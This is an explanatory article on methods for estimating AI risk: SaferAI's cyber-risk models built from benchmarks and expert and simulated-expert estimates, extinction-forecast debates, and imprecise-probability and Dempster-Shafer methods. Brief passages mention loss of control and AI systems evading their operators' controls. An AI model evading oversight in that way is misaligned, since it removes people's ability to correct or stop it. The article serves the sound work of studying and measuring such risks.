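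Step three sets a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware against small businesses, the researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplied together, these come to about $102 million of damage a year. The damage per success is the sum of $650,000 in assumed recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

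The data behind such figures are poor, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. One security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $2.73 million. SaferAI's researchers tested whether expert review would catch mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

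Step four links the model to evidence about AI. The researchers chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or ransom negotiation. The researchers still used Cybench to estimate ransom payments, reasoning that it gives some indication of how well an AI could help encrypt files.

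The researchers also had to simplify what a score means. The best AI agent with published results had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest, which add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers treated the agent as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The resulting estimates therefore describe a simplified agent, whereas the real one solved some hard tasks and not all of the easier ones.

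### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Step five is to ask experts how AI at each level would change each quantity. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to break into a company's network if it had full use of an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. SaferAI used a form of Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

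For every question, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first and the confidence afterwards is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ransomware model has ten quantities and five levels of AI for each, so an expert had to answer 50 questions in each of the two rounds. Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion.

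In the discussion, some experts doubted that AI would bring many new gangs into ransomware, because the main obstacles are money and reputation. One criminal organisation, LockBit, had asked newcomers to deposit one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. A verbal rating of the overall risk would have hidden this disagreement about a single term.

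The experts' answers also suggest that some of them misjudged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert seems to have ignored the no-AI baseline, giving an estimate three times lower. The correlation measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the group's consensus could also be wrong.

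Because this process is slow and expensive, human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because they were all the same language model. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the researchers had told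 them that it could also solve all the easier ones.

### What the cyber models estimate

The sixth step combines the estimates by simulation. A computer first fits a distribution to each expert's range for each quantity. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats this draw many times (100,000 in the published ransomware results), and the products form a distribution of expected yearly damage. Because all the values in a draw come from the same expert, a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied by each other.

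The table shows results for ransomware attacks on small businesses, based on the simulated experts. "Current AI" means the best systems of October 2025, so those rows are already dated.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, current AI | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group each year, current AI | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, current AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
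| Expected yearly damage, current AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Expected yearly damage, AI that solves the hardest selected tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 95th percentile for damage with current AI is almost 200 times the 5th, so quoting only the most likely value, $103 million, would be false precision. That value's closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

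The estimated risk with current AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from a larger number of attacks, and in others from attacks being more successful or more damaging.

Risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the method handles uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, it calculates the mean from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

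$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range from 5 to 45, so its mean is 15. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by a third, although nobody has predicted that AI will reduce it. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

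The ranges in the table describe uncertainty about *average* yearly damage, not how much damage could vary from year to year. An attack with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss has an average cost of $1 billion a year, but in most years it costs nothing. The methodology paper says the method can support claims such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but the simulation gives the probability that average annual damage exceeds $Y. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those risks separately.

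The models also hold defences constant and leave out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. If attacks became easier and more profitable, more criminals would probably join in, which would push damage above the estimate. Victims would also spend more on security, which would push damage down. Experts asked directly for the total damage could allow for both effects, but it would then be hard to tell which assumptions had produced their answer.

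Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the models can still help set priorities, for example by showing which stage of an attack benefits most from AI. These comparisons also need care, because the two apparent falls in risk came partly from the width of the simulated experts' ranges.

People can at least notice when a numerical model is wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to detect. It would still be hard to prove that AI had caused it, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

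The method is harder to apply to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Such a risk has no baseline without AI and no record of past cases. The methodology paper says the approach should extend to loss of control, but SaferAI's researchers have since described their work on it as very different and more qualitative.

### Wider searches for what could go wrong

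A model of nine known attacks omits any attack that nobody has considered. Probabilistic risk assessment, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapt to AI, starts with a broader search for what could go wrong. In a nuclear power station, engineers trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each, often from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

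Wisakanto and colleagues start from a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can act on. Assessors ask what hazards each could create and trace how the harm might spread through society, recording their evidence and assumptions. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving point probabilities. SaferAI's researchers warn that such a wide search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

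The history of nuclear safety gives some reason to estimate probabilities early, even if the estimates are disputed. The first major probabilistic study of reactors, published in the United States in 1975, found that small failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents that had worried regulators. The study attracted heavy criticism, including of its probabilities, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors, the kind of small failures the study had identified, led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

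*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes using fiction to find unforeseen harms, and warns against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. The approach is modelled on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Nothing like this has happened in Atlanta, but an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers near that corner.

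For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as a terrorist using a model to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened. The agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another story. In the simplest version of the mathematics, total losses up to time $t$ are

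$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If catastrophes of some type happen on average once in 50 years and cost $50 billion each, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Each new story can add a type of event that was missing from the sum.

Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. They argue that the process can reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once someone sets out each step. But vivid detail often makes a story seem more believable, even though every added detail makes it less probable. An attack on one street corner at 11 a.m. is a tiny part of the risk of such attacks, so the underwriters would have to decide how many similar events each story represents.

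The terrorism example also supports only half of the proposal. Insurers were asked mainly for their losses if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb was, and they know a lot about property and medical costs. They have no comparable records for estimating the probability that someone will use AI to make a nerve agent, so that number would still depend on judgement.

### Forecasts of extinction

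People who forecast human extinction usually give a probability for the entire chain of events. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money. The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report them in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

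| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Few people changed their minds, despite the payments.

The institute then ran a follow-up study, the Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk, to find out why. It brought together people who were concerned about existential risk from AI and people who were sceptical, so that they could work together to identify the source of their disagreement and look for developments that would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability at 0.25 and the sceptical group at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview. The two sides did agree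 on some of the negative effects AI might have in the longer run.

Averaging the two figures would not show which worldview is closer to the truth, and the result would depend on the type of average. The ordinary mean of 0.25 and 0.001 is about 0.126, roughly eight times the geometric mean, which treats ratios equally and is about 0.016.

### Are the forecasts too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers, though they don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

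One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers can do this for car accidents, and forecasters can do it roughly for wars or broken treaties. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

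A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to destroy agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with the end of humanity.

The only remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such records are valuable in geopolitics but say they can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. By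 their calculation, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F would get the better Brier score.

That figure assumes that F and G forecast different events and that we compare only their overall scores. Checking G's lowest forecasts separately requires far fewer events. Suppose G assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one happening. A few hundred comparable events can therefore show that a forecast is far too high. We don't have a few hundred events comparable to extinction, so we have to rely mainly on the argument about the lack of similar cases.

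Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why published estimates may be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which makes it safer to guess high. Forecasters with very uncertain beliefs get the best expected score by reporting the mean, which can be far above the median. For example, if you think there is a 75% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 25% chance that it is 10%, your median is 0.01% and your mean is about 2.5%.

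They suggest that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by a person's true belief. But for a decision based on expected harm, the mean is the right figure, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the risk really is 10%. Reporting the mean of 2.5% does not exaggerate the risk in that case, though the figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

Numerical probabilities can also be a poor way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would set the limit for a techno-optimist about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer policies that do some good even if the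 risk is negligible.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when writing the reply, answers that everyone who recommends a policy is already making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. The question is fair, because their claim compares two probabilities that, by their own argument, nobody can reliably estimate. They could reply that they aren't using the claim to ask a government to restrict anyone's freedom, so they need less evidence than people who are.

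Hickman's main argument is that numbers let people state how new evidence would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worried person had given it an 80% chance and raises the estimate only to 10.2%.

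The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards, gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate of the total risk. To be consistent, the estimate could rise to one in 10,000 at most after the attack. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely". But the worried person's numbers are consistent and could still be far too high.

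Hickman also disagrees that changing forecasts are a sign of unreliability. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate was 45% on 28 January 2022 and jumped to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example shows how a forecast can combine scattered evidence, though a single success is weak evidence of calibration. Narayanan and Kapoor also already accept that forecasting can work for war.

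### What a good record on AI progress shows

The two sides agree that people should make and score forecasts about nearer developments in AI. Hickman suggests trusting people less on AI if its progress constantly surprises them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on these forecasts is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones, provided the questions are unambiguous and measure something that matters.

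By that standard, the participants in the 2022 tournament did badly on AI. They generally underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. The median forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

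These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote that if we trust any extinction estimates, we should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. On the Olympiad question, the specialists came closer. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore deserve less confidence to the extent that they assume slow AI progress. A single surprise about the speed of AI progress can also make many forecasts wrong at once, so several such errors provide less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests.

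How much a sceptic should move depends on where the low estimate came from. If extinction from AI requires very advanced AI, its probability is the chance that such AI arrives in time, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. Suppose a sceptic reached 0.1% by multiplying a 20% chance of very advanced AI by a 0.5% chance of extinction given that AI. If recent progress convinces the sceptic that such AI is certain to arrive, the total rises to 0.5%. That is five times the original estimate but still only a fiftieth of the concerned group's 25%. (The 20% and 0.5% are invented.)

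Forecasts of test and contest results bear mainly on when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result may have no special insight into whether people could control advanced AI or what it would do if they couldn't. Forecasts of smaller harms, such as the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks or the number of times an AI system evades its operators' controls, are closer to what the two groups disagree about and can be scored within a few years. Even a forecaster who did well on those would be extrapolating from harms that people survived and could correct.

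## Can uncertainty be measured without a single probability?

Some forecasts of human extinction from AI differ 250-fold, so the evidence probably doesn't support any one of them exactly. An analyst can instead give a range of probabilities, or separate figures for the evidence on each side and for what remains unknown. These methods have exact mathematical rules, so they avoid the vagueness of a word such as "low". But they need further rules for combining opinions and making decisions, and the choice of rule can greatly change the answer.

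### Ranges and sets of probabilities

Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the bias of a second. A probability of 50% for heads seems reasonable for both, but you have much more evidence about the first coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this a difference in the weight of evidence (how much there is) rather than its balance (which side it favours). With imprecise probabilities, you can give heads a probability of 50% for the first coin and a range from 0 to 100% for the second.

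In the standard version of the theory, a set $P$ of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. The limits of the members' probabilities for an event $X$ are its lower and upper probabilities:

$$\underline{P}(X) = \inf_{p \in P} p(X) \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \sup_{p \in P} p(X) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } X)$$

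If the range for a catastrophe is 1% to 10%, the range for no catastrophe is 90% to 99%. When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by the ordinary rules of probability.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on the subject, explains the two limits as betting prices. If a ticket pays $100 when the catastrophe happens, someone with a range of 1% to 10% would buy it for $1 or less, sell it for $10 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 4% would have to be willing to buy at any price below $4 and sell at any price above it. Walley thinks it is often more reasonable to decline both, because "there are limits to the power of reason" when information is scarce.

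An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both preferences make sense if probabilities can be ranges. Red has a probability of exactly one third, while blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and in each pair people choose the bet with known odds. Some economists reply that people are just wary of whoever is offering the bet, and some experiments have found the pattern less often.

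A set can also preserve a disagreement that an average would distort. Suppose two experts agree that two steps towards a disaster are independent, but one gives each step a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/2 for each step and 5/18, or about 28%, for both together. If the steps were independent, the chance of both would be only 25%. The average therefore implies that the steps tend to occur together, which neither expert believes.

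### Belief and Plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory gives each claim two numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against a star. You know that two sides are blank, so Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Lohn records the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

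Dempster-Shafer theory suits evidence about how reliable a source is. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, Belief in his guilt is 0.8, but Belief in his innocence is 0 rather than 0.2. The remaining 20% supports neither guilt nor innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have accused the right man.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it. Two experts who both say 25% might give quite different answers. One might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], like someone who knows the odds of a gamble. The other might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is close to admitting total ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell that more research might help the second expert a lot and the first not at all.

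Lohn also expects the extra questions to produce some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could motivate stronger policies. A high Plausibility is a poor reason to act on its own, because with no evidence either way, the Plausibility that AI will cause a catastrophe and the Plausibility that it will prevent one are both 1.

### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and each assigns everything else to certainty that there will be none. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies the figures pair by pair:

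- Both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Plausibility is the same, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The combined triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

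The result depends more on how the analyst interprets the original 15% and 20%. The table shows three interpretations from Lohn's brief. In the third, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the analyst does with the remainder | Belief to Plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief to Plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
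| Treats it as certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.042 to 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Treats it as certainty, then discounts each expert to 30% reliability | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines opinions of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, whereas a set of probabilities containing both opinions would run from 15% to 20%. Lohn points out that this result agrees with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. The calculation starts from even odds, so each expert's figure counts as separate evidence *against* a catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%.

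Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If B had just repeated A's 15%, Dempster's rule would lower the combined figure to 3%, although nobody had learned anything new. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. It combines the discounted triplets from the last row of the table into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between the two originals.

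Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, devised a well-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations, which hold 99.99% of the probability, and returns a Belief of 1 in a tumour. Yager's rule gives a tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

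Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If both zeros were correct, a tumour would be the only possibility left. But people often say zero when they mean "very unlikely". If an analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, the rule gives a tumour a Belief of about 0.01 and gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each. This small allowance for error removes the absurd result, but the analyst has to remember to make it.

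Lohn says that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that none is always best. He also says that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, though they might be more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than whether the expert's claims are true. There have been too few AI catastrophes to find out. Lohn mainly aims to describe and communicate uncertainty better.

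### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, this gives the intuitive answer of 1/3. But it also turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 25%, even though the evidence amounts to less than half a percent of what the expert would need to know. The formula breaks down when all the evidence is on one side. It turns [0.001, 0, 0.999] into 100%, although there is almost no evidence for a catastrophe.

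Philippe Smets, another theorist of belief functions, proposed a different conversion, the pignistic rule (from the Latin for a bet). It divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes 0.001 + 0.996/2, or 49.9%, which is almost twice Lohn's figure.

The difference affects Lohn's point that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and people who put it at 25% could have the same Belief in a catastrophe. Their triplets might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. The pignistic rule, however, converts those triplets to about 25% and 50%, so a 250-fold gap shrinks to a twofold one. Nobody can tell which triplets the forecasters had in mind without asking them.

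An equal split isn't neutral either, because it depends on how someone lists the outcomes. With total ignorance, "catastrophe" gets 1/2 if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but 1/3 if the alternatives are "minor harm" and "no harm". Subjective Logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, makes the choice explicit by adding a base rate to the triplet, meaning the probability to use in the absence of evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use it to assess safety arguments. The probability is

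$$\text{probability} = \text{belief} + \text{base rate} \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 49.9% with a base rate of 50%, as before, but about 1.1% with a base rate of 1%. Almost all of the result comes from the base rate, which the evidence does not provide.

### The case for a single number

The oldest argument for ordinary probabilities is about sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call Dutch books. Suppose you think $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and $80 is fair for one that pays $100 if there isn't. A bookmaker can sell you both for $110. Exactly one will pay out, so you are certain to lose $10. You can avoid such losses only if your prices obey the rules of probability.

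Walley answers this argument by allowing separate buying and selling prices. Someone who would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and $90 for the second can't lose money by buying both, since they cost $91 together and return $100. The threat of a sure loss rules out inconsistent prices, but it doesn't show that a person must be willing to buy or sell at every price.

The statistician Dennis Lindley argued from forecasting scores instead. He showed in 1982 that, for a broad class of scoring rules, people whose numbers are neither probabilities nor convertible into them could have scored better whatever happened. Suppose someone uses the Beliefs for the half-seen die as forecasts, giving 1/6 to a star and 1/3 to a blank. The squared errors add up to 0.81 if a star comes up and 0.47 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 5/12 and 7/12 would give lower totals in both cases, 0.68 and 0.35. The pignistic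 rule also produces 5/12 and 7/12.

Lindley's result is a good reason not to use Belief as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using Belief only to describe the evidence, or to reporting a range, which gives no single number to score. But a range is harder to check against a long series of outcomes than a point probability is, because a sufficiently wide range fits any outcome.

Joyce replies that a single number is more precise than thin evidence can justify, even if it helps people to bet consistently. He also rejects the idea that people's choices reveal everything about their beliefs and preferences. For example, if you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of pay should decide it, but if you are undecided it may not, even though you will eventually have to choose one.

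Supporters of single probabilities can instead represent the weight of evidence by how much new evidence would change the number. If you initially consider every possible bias of the unknown coin equally likely, a single head raises your probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. For a coin that has already come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. An AI evaluator could likewise report a 4% risk and how much a bad test result would raise it. This gives some of the same information as a range, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would not justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin.

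### When evidence makes a range wider

New information can make a range of probabilities wider, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%.

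The coin lands with the claim facing up. This side is heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim, which for you runs from 0 to 100%. You would have ended up with the same range if the denial had landed facing up. White finds this absurd, because you knew in advance that either result would replace a firm 50% with complete ignorance.

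Defenders reply that the result is informative to anyone with an opinion about the claim. Someone 90% sure of it should now be 90% sure of heads, and someone 10% sure should be 10% sure. A committee containing both people is right to become divided about heads. Even so, dilation shows that the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how much evidence someone has. It also undermines the usual assumption that free information can't make a decision harder.

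Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, since they may never become narrower. A starting range of 0 to 100% for a hypothesis usually stays the same, because the committee has members arbitrarily close to certainty on both sides. Walley accepts this as a consequence of starting with complete ignorance and recommends slightly narrower ranges for practical work. If the range is 1% to 99% and a test result is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is false, the range becomes about 0.01% to 50%. The upper limit falls by half only because the starting range excluded probabilities above 99%.

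### Choosing with a range

The best action may depend on which probability in a range is used. Suppose a developer thinks the probability of serious harm from releasing a model is between 1% and 10%. In the invented pay-offs below, restrictions reduce both the benefits and the severity of the harm.

| Option | Pay-off without serious harm | Pay-off with serious harm | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% |
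|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | −95 | 4 | −5 |
| Release with restrictions | 3 | −37 | 2.6 | −1 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release is best if the probability is below about 3.3%, restrictions are best from there to 7.5%, and delay is best above 7.5%. The range includes probabilities from all three regions, so it does not determine which option to choose. Decision theorists have proposed various rules for choosing in such cases.

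| Rule | Release | Release with restrictions | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: choose the best worst-case expected value | −5 | −1 | 0 | Delay |
| Maximax: choose the best best-case expected value | 4 | 2.6 | 0 | Release |
| Equal weight: average the best and worst expected values | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Restrictions |
| Minimax regret: minimise the largest shortfall from the best option | 5 | 1.4 | 4 | Restrictions |

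Maximin suits a cautious developer, but its result depends only on the upper end of the range. If the range ended at 7% instead of 10%, the worst expected value with restrictions would be 0.2, and a developer using maximin would choose restrictions over delay. The upper end of a range for an AI catastrophe is often a guess, so two cautious people could decide differently because their guesses differ slightly. The equal-weight rule gives the same results here as a point probability of 5.5%, the middle of the range, so a developer who uses it gains little from stating a range.

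Other rules deliberately leave the choice open. The philosopher Isaac Levi permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Walley is more permissive and rejects an option only if a single alternative is better throughout the range. Both rules would allow all three options in the example. This accurately reflects what the evidence supports, but a developer then needs some other reason to choose.

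Adam Elga, another philosopher, argues that this freedom leads to irrational choices. In a version of his example, someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. Bet A wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, while bet B does the reverse. If your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 100%, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15, so it seems permissible to refuse each one. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. A person with any single probability of heads would accept at least one bet, because A is favourable if that probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%.

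Elga originally claimed that no reasonable rule for probability ranges could require accepting at least one of the two bets, but he later acknowledged counterexamples. Maximin can require this if you plan ahead. Once you have accepted A, adding B turns a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5, so under maximin you would accept B, and you can foresee this when deciding about A. Maximin leads you to refuse both only if you judge each bet in isolation. Other philosophers reply that refusing both can be reasonable. Even if Elga were right about decisions, it would not follow that thin evidence supports an exact belief.

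### Testing confidence in safety arguments

Safety engineers have used some of these methods in practice. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence such as a test result. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in the smaller ones.

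The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; followed by a shorter paper in 2017) examined 12 of these methods. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used networks of conditional probabilities, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the methods' published examples, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. The other three had no published example suitable for the test.

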